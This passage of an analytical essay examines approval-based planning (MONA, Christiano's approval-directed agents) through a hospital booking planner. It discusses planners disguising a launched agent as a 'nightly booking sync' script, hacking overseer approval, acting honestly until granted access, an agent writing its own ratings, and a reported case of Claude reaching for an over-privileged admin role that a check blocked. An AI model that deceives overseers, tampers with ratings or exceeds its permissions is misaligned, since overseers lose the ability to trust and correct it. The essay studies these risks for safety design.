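A direct test wouldn't be difficult to build. Researchers could simulate the booking project and let a planner choose between a fixed list and launching a separate, frozen agent. They could train one version of the planner on the final number of bookings and others with MONA, each on ratings from a simulated manager who distrusts agents, likes them or has no opinion. They would mainly measure how often each version launched the agent. If the argument about later rewards is right, launches should fall sharply under the distrustful manager and stay common under the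 one who likes agents. They could then let the planner describe the agent in its own words and count how often the distrustful manager approved the plan without realizing it involved an agent.

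## How does optimization for outcomes return through approval?

Optimization for outcomes can return through approval because overseers care about outcomes. They rate a plan partly by the results they expect, and sometimes they look at its actual results before rating it. A planner that searches hard for high ratings can also find plans that the overseer overrates. The planner may also come to pursue results directly, because doing so helps it predict ratings.

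### Results the overseer expects

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano advises Hugh, the overseer, to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. MONA also relies on the overseer's forecasts. Co-author David Lindner said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the immediate reward for an intermediate step is often zero, so for much of a long project the overseer's forecast makes up nearly the whole score.

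People using this method should consider whether a plan will succeed when they rate it, as a hospital manager should when rating a booking plan. In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano wrote that such systems "only have as much foresight as the user", and that in some sense this is why they are robust.

But the manager will base many of her forecasts on earlier results. Suppose the hospital has already launched ten agents on other projects, and each had a 10% chance of making room by cancelling patients' follow-up appointments. The chance that at least one did so is about 65%. If the manager saw only how quickly the projects finished, she remembers ten successes and expects an eleventh. Although she rated every launch before its results came in, the results she saw raise her rating of the next one, and any harm she didn't see has no effect on it. She could reduce this problem by having someone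 investigate a few of the old projects thoroughly before she relies on their record.

An overseer who knows exactly what will happen can still cause trouble. In Christiano's bridge example, Hugh knew whether the bridge would hold, so he gave a rating of 1 to the action that would in fact turn out best and 0 to everything else. Arthur risked a collapse because he was maximizing his chance of picking that action, however bad the alternative might be. Although Hugh supplied the rating, Arthur was optimizing for outcomes with a very crude measure of value.

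The same could happen with the booking agent. Suppose launching it is the best choice unless it cancels follow-up appointments, which the planner thinks is 10% likely. The planner also believes the manager knows whether the agent would cancel them. If she rates the best plan 1 and the other 0, the launch has an expected rating of 0.9 and the fixed list 0.1, so the planner recommends the launch. If she instead rates a harmless launch 1, the fixed list 0.6 and a harmful launch −4, the launch has an expected rating of $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.5$, so the planner recommends the list.

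Christiano's other remedy doesn't need a carefully chosen scale. Hugh could rate each action by how good it was given what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing the bridge gets a high rating only if Arthur *knows* it is safe. The manager would then mark the launch down because nobody had checked what the agent does with follow-up appointments, even if she knew that it leaves them alone. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that this would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities Arthur was considering. A planner that proposes an agent should therefore have to list what it doesn't know about the agent.

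### Results the overseer looks at

Christiano's 2014 essay is more relaxed about results than MONA is. Among the resources that Hugh can use in his imagined deliberation, it lists powerful computers, many assistants, very long periods of time and "the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight makes a large difference even if no real result ever reaches Hugh. If Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate a plan $p$ after seeing what it led to, and Hugh would rate those results by their value $U$, then

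$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,R(p)\,\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(\text{results of } p)\,\right]$$

and the expectation is Arthur's. The approval-scored planner has become an outcome-scored one, and an agent gets credit for everything Arthur thinks it would achieve. Hindsight has a real benefit too, since Hugh might notice the cancelled appointments. But he would have to find them among everything else the agent did, and a planner could favor agents whose harms he would miss.

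Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct an approval reward, roughly from the safest to the least safe. They expect that making the reward depend more on outcomes will generally raise measured rewards and reduce safety. The table applies their list to the hospital. This application is an inference, since they do not discuss plans that create agents. The last column covers re-invocation, where the staff plan to show the planner new figures later and follow its advice.

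| How the manager arrives at her approval | Credit for launching an agent | Credit for consulting the planner again |
|---|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the project herself | What she foresees | None |
| She predicts how useful the step is if the planner continues | What she foresees | What she foresees |
| She asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | What the predictor foresees | What the predictor foresees |
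| She finishes the project herself in a simulator | All the agent's simulated results | None |
| She lets the planner finish it in a simulator | All the agent's simulated results | All the planner's simulated results |
| She lets the planner finish it in the real hospital | All the real results | All the real results |

When the manager imagines finishing the project herself, she approves a step only if it would help her do so. Farquhar and colleagues count this among the safest options but also the most restrictive, because she has to be able to complete the whole plan. They expect that it will often be better for her to predict how useful a step would be if the planner carried on, without seeing what the planner does next. People can usually judge a plan more easily than they can produce one. The drawback is that she now approves of consulting the planner again if she expects its later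 advice to be good. Neither option rewards an advantage that she can't see, because her approval still depends on what she expects.

Advantages that she can't see can affect her judgment of a plan once she hands the forecast to somebody better informed. Suppose she opens a prediction market on whether all the bookings will be on one list by June. Some traders work out that the "nightly booking sync" script is really an agent, so they bet heavily that the project will succeed, and the price rises to 95%. Their forecast is correct, but the market question didn't cover whether she would want an agent, and she reads the price as a recommendation. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar warning about their loan task, where traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and predict a high reward without mentioning that it was unintended.

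She could have traders bet on a different question, such as how she would rate the script after a week of inspecting it. That would reward them for pointing out the agent. But to settle the bets, she would have to carry out some of the inspections, and they would have to be good enough to find an agent.

With a simulator, nobody has to foresee the agent's advantages. In the simulation, the manager takes over after the planner's first step. If that step switched on the script, the script keeps running while she works, the bookings fill up, and she approves of the step. Farquhar and colleagues say that this method prevents hacks the overseer is very unlikely to complete, but not ones she might complete without realizing. The planner could even gain by influencing her. If the script came with a note asking staff to click "accept all" each morning, she might do so and give the script the access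 it lacked. A version of this failure occurred in the loan task when the researchers based approval on a frozen model's decisions.

If the planner also finishes the project in the simulator, consulting it regains its full advantage. A perfect simulator would create much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one leaves out parts of the real world, and the planner gains nothing by using those parts. For instance, if the simulated hospital has no email, an agent gets no credit for being able to email patients. Farquhar and colleagues call this better than nothing, though it gives up most of the benefit. Running everything in the real hospital and calculating approval from the final reward recreates reinforcement learning, which loses the remaining benefit.

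For a planner that can launch agents, the sharpest change in the list is from forecasts to simulated results. Even in the simulator with the manager in control, an agent launched in the first step would bring in all of its advantages after the planner itself had stopped acting. A designer who saw the list only as a gradual scale might miss this and choose that simulator as a reasonable compromise. The researchers left it to future work to measure where on the list the best balance lies. Such a study should include tasks where the planner can launch something that continues without it.

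Ratings that arrive after a launch create another problem. For systems that can only learn from examples, *Approval directed agents* describes a version in which Hugh can rate any action at any later time. Arthur chooses the action that he expects would get the highest rating if Hugh rated it. Christiano argues that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate the ratings, but notes that someone other than Hugh might be able to enter them. In the worst case, Arthur's own change of behavior could give that person the opportunity.

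A launched agent could play that role. If Arthur predicts that the booking agent would get into the ratings database and give its own launch full marks, launching it becomes his top-rated action. The prediction then comes true because he acted on it. This can happen even if Arthur doesn't want control of the database. Christiano wrote that he wouldn't use this version in a high-stakes situation. The hospital could avoid the problem by accepting only ratings that the manager stored before the launch.

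### Plans the overseer overrates

Even if the manager rates every step in advance and on her own judgement, the planner can score well by *approval hacking*, which means producing a step that looks better to her than it is. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA system still has an incentive to make a human rater believe an action will turn out well. They compare this incentive to sycophancy, where a chatbot earns good ratings by agreeing with its user's mistaken beliefs.

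In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes predicts that this would develop gradually. An AI would begin by explaining clearly to its auditors why it was proposing a step. Its explanations would then grow more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation, and eventually into disinformation wherever the auditors couldn't check. Farquhar and colleagues also say that letting the system explain itself before it is rated can make this kind of hacking more likely, though they still allow such explanations.

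Byrnes reports Karnofsky's answer that making proposals look better than they are isn't the sort of habit that leads to an AI escaping human control, and is inclined to agree. But this argument, like Christiano's claim that mistakes in approval "fail gracefully", is more convincing for a rota change than for a proposal that launches an agent.

A strong search makes overrated plans more likely to win. Suppose the manager would rate the agent at 15 if she understood it, and she rates the fixed list at 36. Each way of disguising the agent as an ordinary script makes her misjudge it by a random amount, which is zero on average and has a standard deviation of 10 points. A disguised version beats the list if she overrates it by more than 21 points, which has a probability $q$ of about 1.8%. If the planner considers $n$ versions and her errors are independent, the chance that at least one version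 beats the list is

$$1 - (1 - q)^{n}$$

With ten versions the chance is about 16%, and with a hundred it is about 83%. If the manager becomes more careful, so that her errors have a standard deviation of 7 points, the chance with a hundred versions falls to about 13%, but it rises to about 74% if the planner considers a thousand. A manager who understands one disguise will probably see through similar ones, so real errors are not independent and these figures exaggerate the benefit of trying trivial variations. Still, the planner can generate more versions much faster than the manager can improve her judgement.

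Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, considers this a reason to abandon the whole design. He argued in 2022 that a system motivated to get high evaluations for its plans will search for whatever fools the evaluator, whoever that is. In one of his examples, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. If she made him care about working hard, he would look for ways to concentrate in class, but if she made him care about doing what she would evaluate as working hard, he would have a reason to study her blind spots.

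Turner objects to a system that *wants* high evaluations, which he distinguishes from grading a system's behavior during training. He accepts that the problem should be mild if the system has only a few actions to choose from, but it becomes serious when a single action can be something like three paragraphs of English. A hospital planner that can only swap shifts would then be fairly safe, but one that writes plans and scripts could mislead people in many ways.

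Every planner relies on some evaluation that could be wrong, which is one reply to Turner. An outcome-scored planner ranks plans by its own forecasts, and if it compares enough plans, it will tend to pick one whose results it has overestimated. But it still expects the plan it picks to work, while an approval-scored planner can correctly predict that a plan will fail and pick it anyway because the manager will like it. A more intelligent planner will make fewer forecasting errors, but it may also find more of the manager's errors.

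Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, takes up a more hopeful comparison that Abram Demski made in 2018. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's proposed way of building such agents, which Byrnes doesn't expect to work well.) An AI that tries to maximize the rating a person eventually gives has a reason to manipulate that person. If the person instead judges the plan as they are now, a plan to brainwash them gets a low rating, because they haven't been brainwashed yet. This deals with Armstrong's tool that rewires people's minds so that they agree with it, but not with the "nightly booking sync" script, which misleads the manager as she is today.

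The manager also cannot judge every plan herself. Byrnes points out that one person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that useful AI systems would need billions or trillions of judgements. The planner must therefore use a learned model of her, which may be wrong where she would have been right. For example, the model might give the script 95 when she would have recognized the agent and given the script 15.

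The manager can catch the model's mistakes more easily than her own, because she can read the winning plan before anyone carries it out. Christiano similarly recommends that in high-stakes situations, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur also asks when he only thinks he knows. If the hospital required the manager to review every script that can change appointments, she would catch the scripts that only the model overrates, but not those that fool her as well.

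Byrnes thinks people sometimes judge their plans by how an imagined overseer would react, and that this can discourage deception. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and badly wants his approval. Alex could probably get it by pretending to be honest. But when he considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled, which makes him less inclined to carry it out. This is some evidence that intelligence and this kind of restraint can go together. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build it into an AI, and he notes that Alex's other motives might outweigh this one. One commenter on the post worried that nothing would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good.

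Christiano's idea of applying approval to Arthur's internal decisions would be a more thorough solution. *Approval directed agents* grants that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake, but argues that an agent whose internal steps also needed approval would not search for them. To find a script that misleads the manager, a planner has to do something like compare wordings to see which she will misread. She would not approve of that comparison, so even if she approved the script, the planner would not have chosen it "for approved reasons", as Christiano puts it.

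The idea answers Turner's objection if somebody can build it, but approval can't guide every step of a computation. A program moves data from one register to another because that is its next instruction, and checking whether Hugh approves would itself require moving data. Christiano accepts this, and suggests that low-level steps could follow simple rules that people choose because they lead to approved behavior. A sceptic quoted in IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* replies that approval-maximization still picks the action with the highest score. Unless someone specifies the mathematics to replace this, the proposal may amount to the same thing and have the same problems. MONA doesn't solve this, because it rewards the system's actions and leaves the thinking within each step unsupervised.

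A more practical remedy for overrating would be to show the overseer simulated outcomes, as Liang and colleagues proposed for sycophancy in 2025. An overseer who saw the simulated hospital cancelling follow-up appointments might well withdraw her approval of the script. But this moves the method down the table above, to the point where an agent's simulated results count in its favor. For future superhuman systems, Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be safer to rely on foresight and guard against misleading single steps with other methods, such as AI assistance for overseers. If the planner can launch agents, the hospital could perhaps use the simulation only to reject plans, so that a bad result would block a launch but a good one would not raise the plan's rating. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the planner would still gain by finding agents whose harm the simulation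 misses.

### Goals that help predict ratings

So far we have assumed that the planner's only goal is a good rating from the manager for its next proposal. But a system trained to earn good ratings may learn a different goal. Christiano noticed this problem in 2014, when he considered searching through possible agents as black boxes and keeping those that scored well on some measure of approval. He warned that an agent that maximized his reported approval in test cases might not do so elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably maximize their number of descendants, although evolution selected them for it. He thought developers were unlikely to build a whole system this way. But training a large neural network on ratings has much in common with such a search, since developers choose the ratings and have little direct control over the goals the network learns.

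Byrnes explains how a goal about the future could arise even if training is perfectly myopic:

1. An auditor judges a proposal partly by what she thinks it will lead to.
2. What she expects has something to do with what will actually happen.
3. An AI that forecasts what will actually happen can therefore predict her ratings better.
4. In training, good forecasts and high ratings tend to go together, so the AI may come to want the forecast results themselves.

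Byrnes accepts that training, if designers set it up properly, will correct an AI that gives up reward now for something later. But he argues that wanting good results will usually help the AI do well in the very next audit, so training will normally strengthen that desire. Suppose that in 98 of 100 training cases, the plan the manager rates highest is also the one that would complete the most bookings. A planner that wants completed bookings earns the top rating in those 98 cases, so training can discourage that desire only in the other two. Byrnes also expects that if several goals predict the rewards equally well, his kind of AI will keep whichever one it finds first.

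A planner that wants high ratings might produce the "nightly booking sync" script by chance, because the disguise scores well, but one that wants completed bookings has a reason to get an agent running and therefore to disguise it. It might propose honest plans for months, since those also get bookings done, and propose the script only once the hospital had given it enough access for the agent to work. The manager could give the script a low rating afterwards, but as Byrnes says of such cases, the corrective signal would come too late.

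Byrnes's argument is about AI that learns through trial and error and plans with a model of the world, somewhat as he thinks the human brain does. He warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. He also assumes that the AI does a lot of hidden thinking within each step, though he doubts that an AI without it could do very much.

Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic optimization in 2020. Farquhar and colleagues summarize his concern as the risk that a model learns to optimize "in-context", meaning that it pursues results while working on a task, without further training. They agree that myopic training doesn't guarantee shortsighted behavior. For instance, a language model learns to predict one word fragment at a time, yet it writes coherent paragraphs. Similarly, a planner could earn no credit for later results and still produce steps that fit together into a long project,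 including one that launches an agent.

Christiano argued on Arbital that systems guided by human approval are robust to misunderstanding, because even a very rough idea of humans is enough to see that they wouldn't approve of being killed. In his view, a system with roughly the right interpretation would do things like ask the user what to do, which would help correct its remaining errors. As Christiano reports it, Yudkowsky replied that a system predicting humans might learn a generalization such as "the human approves of whatever maximizes expected utility". If its idea of utility was slightly wrong, it could then kill its users because that scored highest.

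Christiano thought this would be a "comically bad" prediction of what a human would approve of, and that the system should at least notice that it was uncertain. Ryan Carey replied that this works if the system samples from the things people typically do, because actions near good ones will probably also be good. But an optimizing system searches for extreme cases, where an unforeseen action may get the highest score.

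Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about killing the users. Launching an agent is a much harder case for him, because it wouldn't be absurd to predict that a manager would approve of it. People approve such launches every day, and whether this one is acceptable depends on details such as who can switch the agent off and what it may change. A planner could understand people well and still get those details wrong. Carey's distinction also offers less protection here, because sampling from typical human decisions would sometimes produce a decision to launch an agent.

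*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* quotes a comment in which Karnofsky accepts that unintended goals are a real danger under process-based supervision, but calls it "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding a system for pursuing unintended outcomes. This is plausible, because if the hospital rewarded completed bookings, every successful launch would directly strengthen the planner's tendency to launch agents. Under approval, that tendency has to grow out of the planner's attempts to predict the manager, and she can discourage it whenever she recognizes it. Byrnes allows that Karnofsky may be right, but says this would only show that outcome-based supervision is even worse. Neither estimates how often such goals would arise.

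Byrnes would find Karnofsky's optimism more convincing for an AI that had learned almost entirely by imitating human writing, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning. Such a system would probably plan ahead only in the ways people typically do, which don't include launching coups against humanity. He doubts that this kind of training could produce a transformative AI. Even if it could, it would not make the planner reluctant to hand a booking project to a program.

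Designers could try to prevent the goal from forming by adding training cases where completed bookings don't go with good ratings. If the manager gave low ratings to plans that would fill every slot by cancelling follow-ups, or by launching an agent nobody could inspect, bookings would predict her ratings less well. With 30 such cases in 100 instead of two, training would have many more chances to discourage the goal. Byrnes is not keen on this kind of approach because it depends on guessing what an AI will find salient and in what order it will learn. He would rather intervene directly on what the system wants, but he had only early research directions for doing so.

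## Will overseers approve of building agents anyway?

Overseers will probably approve of many agents, because people already knowingly launch large numbers of them. Approval scoring moves the decision to delegate from the planner's search to the overseer, so an overseer who favors agents will get them. How much protection remains depends on how well she understands what she is approving. Tests suggest that people who review AI systems' plans and commands often miss serious problems.

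### Choosing to delegate

In Veedrac's 2022 story, the model had to guess at a command for calling itself. Developers now supply one. In a common design, a model can call other models as a tool, so it can split up a task and hand out the parts. The newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* lists parallel subagents among the features of Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so nobody has to trick users of these models into delegating.

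*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one such choice in detail. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. He wanted to move its more than half a million lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept appearing in Bun. He estimated that a small team would need a year. Instead, he ran about 50 workflows in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, over 11 days. In each workflow, one copy of Claude did a task, at least two others looked for faults, and the code then went back to be fixed. The 64 copies he ran in parallel wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak.

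Reading the million lines of code that the port added would take more than 800 hours at 20 lines a minute. Sumner relied on the reviewing copies, on a test suite with a million checks, and on watching the workflows for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he had a reason to present the project well. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed Claude program and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

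Anthropic delegates on a much larger scale in its own research. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026) that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August. Software screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* adds that a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 cases a week reach a person.

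Programmers and AI companies are probably keener on agents than hospital managers are. In these examples, people also chose to delegate without a planner recommending it. But the examples show that an overseer can know a plan involves agents and still want it.

### Do people notice a bad plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an AI assistant's plans. In a simulation, 248 people were given six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying off a credit card. An assistant built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a numbered plan for each task and then carried it out. About half of the participants could edit the plan first, and about half could check and correct each action during execution; some could do both and some neither. The researchers rated three of the six original plans as flawed. Participants said whether they trusted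 each plan to produce the right outcome.

The 127 people who saw the plans but could not edit them trusted good and flawed plans about equally often, at about 87% of the time when averaged over tasks. Some of their trust in the flawed plans was reasonable, because the assistant usually paid off the credit card anyway. Trusting the plan for the currency task was a clearer mistake. It put two trades into one step, although the tutorial had explained that the assistant could perform only one action per step. The assistant never completed the task from that plan, yet between 80% and 89% of these participants trusted the plan.

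Average plan quality fell after editing, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. Editing slightly improved the currency plan but made all three good plans worse. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Checking actions during execution helped more on one task, planning a trip to Japan. The original plan was good, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time without human involvement and 23% of the time when people could correct its actions. Nobody could have found this mistake by reading the plan, because the assistant made it while carrying the plan out. Across the study, about a third of the tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result.

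The model in this study is old. A newer one would write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws might be harder to see. The participants had little at stake, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. A manager who will have to answer complaints from patients may read more carefully. But the flaws were ordinary slips that nobody had tried to hide, so a disguised agent should be harder to find.

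### Permission requests

Coding agents often have to ask their users before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. People evidently push back more when they see a whole proposal, which is encouraging if a planner openly proposes building agents. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were bad.

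Most of the permission requests were probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. To test this, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

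Anthropic was testing its own product, an automated check that it wanted to make the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose. But Anthropic's records of real use also suggest that people tire of permission requests. By its count, 62% of users had either switched them off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them switched off.

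Figures like these would defeat approval scoring in the booking example, where the manager rates the fixed list at 36 and a disguised agent at 95, or at 15 if she recognizes it. If she recognized disguised agents as often as the testers caught dangerous commands, the agent's expected rating would be

$$0.136 \times 15 + 0.864 \times 95 \approx 84$$

so the planner would choose it easily. Even if she gave every agent she recognized −200, the expected rating would be about 55. Late in a long session, with a 5% chance of recognizing the agent, she would have to rate it below about −1,085 for the fixed list to win.

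The automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. At that rate, the agent's expected rating would fall to about 24, and the planner would keep the fixed list. This is a good reason to give overseers AI assistance, but a planner that searches for high ratings would look for whatever the check misses. The safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with synthetic examples of harmful behavior, and the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it.

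In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. Otherwise, people who use this setting have delegated much of the approving as well as the work. A hospital that adopted a similar check would still be using approval, but the manager would exercise her own judgement mainly by setting the rules and deciding to turn the check on.

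### What an overseer needs to know about an agent

The question "Should we use an agent?" is too vague for the manager to answer well. The table compares an agent she could reasonably judge with the one inside the "nightly booking sync" script.

| What the manager should find out | A bounded booking agent | The agent in the nightly script |
|---|---|---|
| Its task | Copy cardiology bookings to the shared list and cancel nothing | Get bookings onto the list |
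| Its permissions | Add entries to one clinic's list | Change anything its account can reach |
| How long it runs | Until Friday or 200 changes, whichever comes first | Every night until somebody removes it |
| How to stop it | Any member of staff can, and the old bookings remain for 30 days | The IT department can, if anyone notices a problem |
| How it is scored | By the manager's ratings of proposed changes | By the number of bookings completed |

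An agent can try to use excessive permissions for a sensible task. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the company's cloud account, but an automated check stopped it. A manager who had approved only "set up billing access" would not have known that she also needed to limit the role.

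The number of agents matters too. Before Sumner ran his workflow on all 1,448 files, he tried it on three. The full run went wrong after about two minutes, when one copy of Claude set aside unfinished changes, another brought some back, and the copies began to interfere with one another's work. Sumner then changed the instructions to forbid the commands that had caused this. The small trial had given him useful information about the translations, but not about what would happen when many agents shared the same files.

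An agent that runs for hours may do so when nobody is available to stop it. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m., letting it run until 5 a.m., and finding three finished pieces of work in the morning. If the hospital's agent changed one appointment a minute for those seven hours, it would change 420 while the staff slept. A limit of 20 changes a night would protect patients better than a stop button. Stopping the agent also wouldn't restore appointments it had already cancelled, so the manager needs to know which changes she could undo.

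An overseer who asks these questions may have trouble getting answers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 leading agents from public information and correspondence with their developers, and finds that most developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society. Even an honest planner who proposes to build on one of these agents may not know how the agent behaves under pressure. The overseer could reasonably rate an agent lower because this information is missing.

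### Is the approved agent itself scored by approval?

Suppose the manager openly approves a booking agent and gives its launch 85 points before any results come in. The planner gets no credit for what the agent later achieves, as MONA requires. But the agent's developer may have trained it on completed bookings, so that it learned to do whatever got bookings completed. If the agent makes 2,000 choices during the project, and one in 500 offers a shortcut that the manager would reject, it might take about four such shortcuts. The manager approved only the launch, but training on results shaped the choices that followed, so approving an agent like this brings back the optimization for results that the planner's scoring excluded.

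The manager should also ask how the agent chooses while it works. An agent trained entirely on approval could try ten ways of scheduling a clinic, measure which fills the most slots, and keep that one. It would then be selecting for results even if its training never did. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight that repeatedly adjust their work to improve evaluation scores. Engineers review the finished code in the morning and can reject it, but only after the agents have searched for higher scores.

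Sumner's agents were scored on both outcomes and approval. They had to make the test suite pass, but other copies of Claude judged their changes beforehand. Each reviewer saw only the proposed change, without the author's reasoning, and was told to assume it was wrong. One reviewer caught code that would have released the same memory twice, although the compiler had accepted it. The test suite also existed before the project started, whereas the model in MONA's coding experiment wrote its own tests.

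Sumner didn't expect the port to work at first, and decided to merge it after a large share of the tests passed. His approval of the finished code therefore depended heavily on results. This is sensible for software with a million independent checks, but a hospital has no comparable way to measure whether it has treated its patients well.

The manager could instead approve an agent that chooses each action by how she would rate it, as Christiano's Arthur does. This agent could still notice a failed booking and try again, because she approves of retries. It would keep much of what made an agent attractive, without a general incentive to complete bookings by any available means. But it could still exploit her mistakes, and someone would have to supply enough ratings to train it. The same question would arise for every agent it launched. If it handed cardiology to a subagent trained on completed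 bookings, approval scoring would stop protecting the cardiology patients.

Watching the agent do routine work won't show whether its developer trained it on approval or on results, because either kind of agent would handle ordinary bookings the same way. The hospital would need the developer's account of the training, and tests in which good results and approval conflict. For instance, it could give the agent a simulated clinic where the only way to fit in a new patient is to cancel somebody's follow-up. This would be a more useful test than a thousand easy bookings, and the agent would pass by leaving the new patient waiting and asking for help.

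### When consent is good enough

One could object that an overseer who understands an agent and approves it is using the system as intended, since approval scoring is supposed to let people decide. If the manager knows what the booking agent may change, when it will stop and how its developer trained it, a planner that refused to recommend it would be overruling her.

Sumner's port supports this view. He spent about three hours working out the translation rules with Claude, ran a small trial, watched the work and changed the instructions when the agents interfered with one another. He could have thrown all the code away until he merged it. Having people approve every line would have been far slower, and the experiment with dangerous commands suggests that tired reviewers would have missed a lot.

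The objection is right about agents with firm limits and overseers who know those limits, but not about every agent that someone launches on purpose. A user who switches off permission requests also chooses deliberately, but agrees to actions that no one has described. Consent can also become outdated. If the manager approves an agent for one clinic in March and the IT department gives it access to six more in June, her original rating no longer applies to what it can do.

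The people who bear the risk may also have no say. Sumner could decide how much of his own project to entrust to agents, but the outpatient manager would be deciding about other people's appointments. Even if she were well informed, she might give too little weight to a patient who cannot easily rebook. The hospital could require a second approval from someone responsible for patient safety whenever an agent can cancel appointments.

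Extra approvals would have to be rare enough for people to take them seriously. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with the automated check on. A hospital could similarly have software screen routine actions and have the manager review only launches, new permissions and extensions of an agent's running time. She might then read two careful proposals a month instead of hundreds of requests. This would be hard to maintain if the hospital came to depend on launching agents quickly. At Anthropic, human review of code had become the bottleneck by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

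## How much capability does approval-based planning give up?

Nobody has measured how much capability approval-based planning gives up on realistic work, and predictions range from a modest loss to a total one. A planner scored by approval skips good steps that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. It also doesn't use agents that she rejects, and it may have to wait for her to judge its proposals. How much these limits reduce capability depends mostly on how well she can judge work that she could not have done herself.

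### The weaker of two abilities

Christiano accepted in 2014 that relying on approval would give up some capability. In his proposal, an AI called Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, the overseer, so the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by the less able of the two. If Arthur is clever enough to predict exactly what Hugh will say, he does what Hugh would have told him to do.

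The ability that matters here is Hugh's ability to judge an action, which may be much greater than his ability to think of it. A hospital's outpatient manager might never come up with the idea of merging two clinics' waiting lists, but see at once that it would work. A rough model shows how much this difference could be worth. Suppose the planner writes $n$ plans that are no better on average than the manager's own, and that the quality of plans follows a bell curve. She rates them all, and her ratings have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality. The plan she rates highest then has an expected quality of

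$$\rho \, m_n$$

standard deviations above her average, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ random draws from the curve. For 100 plans, $m_n$ is about 2.5. With a correlation of 0.6, the top-rated plan would be about 1.5 standard deviations above her average, or better than about 93% of the plans she would write herself.

This planner's only advantage over her is that it writes more plans. But if her ratings were unrelated to quality, the top-rated plan would be no better than average, however many she read. The model also assumes her errors are random, so it overestimates the quality of plans that happen to mislead her.

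### Move 37

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a human overseer could not have predicted the move's advantage, so MONA would have found the move only with great difficulty, if at all.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed MONA co-author David Lindner for the podcast AXRP, doubts that AlphaGo's move is the best example. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played it. When he came back, he thought about it for a long time rather than treating it as a mistake. Commentators found the move unusual but seemed to understand some of the idea. Filan thinks an amateur would have marked it down, but a top professional in 2016 might not have.

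But an approval-scored player chooses a move only if the overseer rates it above every alternative. Suppose a panel of professionals gave move 37 a score of 0.7 and a more ordinary move 0.8, because they understood the ordinary move's purpose. The program would play the ordinary move. Filan himself says the commentators didn't see why move 37 was the best move, so an approval-scored player would probably have passed it over unless the panel had a lot of time or help.

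Filan uses the example of Go openings, where programs overturned much of what people thought they knew. Some of the programs' opening moves look bad until someone plays out the next ten or so moves and finds that the obvious replies don't work. A typical game lasts about 200 moves, so an overseer who could look ten moves ahead might learn to approve of such openings without being able to foresee the whole game.

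The loss also looks larger in Go than it would in many other settings, because winning is exactly what the designers want. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if the reward might be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands could be a discovery or a bad strategy that the reward fails to penalize. A hospital manager who sees bookings rise under a plan she can't understand doesn't know whether the planner has found a better system or is cancelling follow-up appointments. If the plan would gain 30 points in the first case and lose 100 in the second, she should refuse it unless she is at least 77% confident that it is a real improvement, even though she will sometimes reject a good plan.

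### Why Byrnes expects a very high cost

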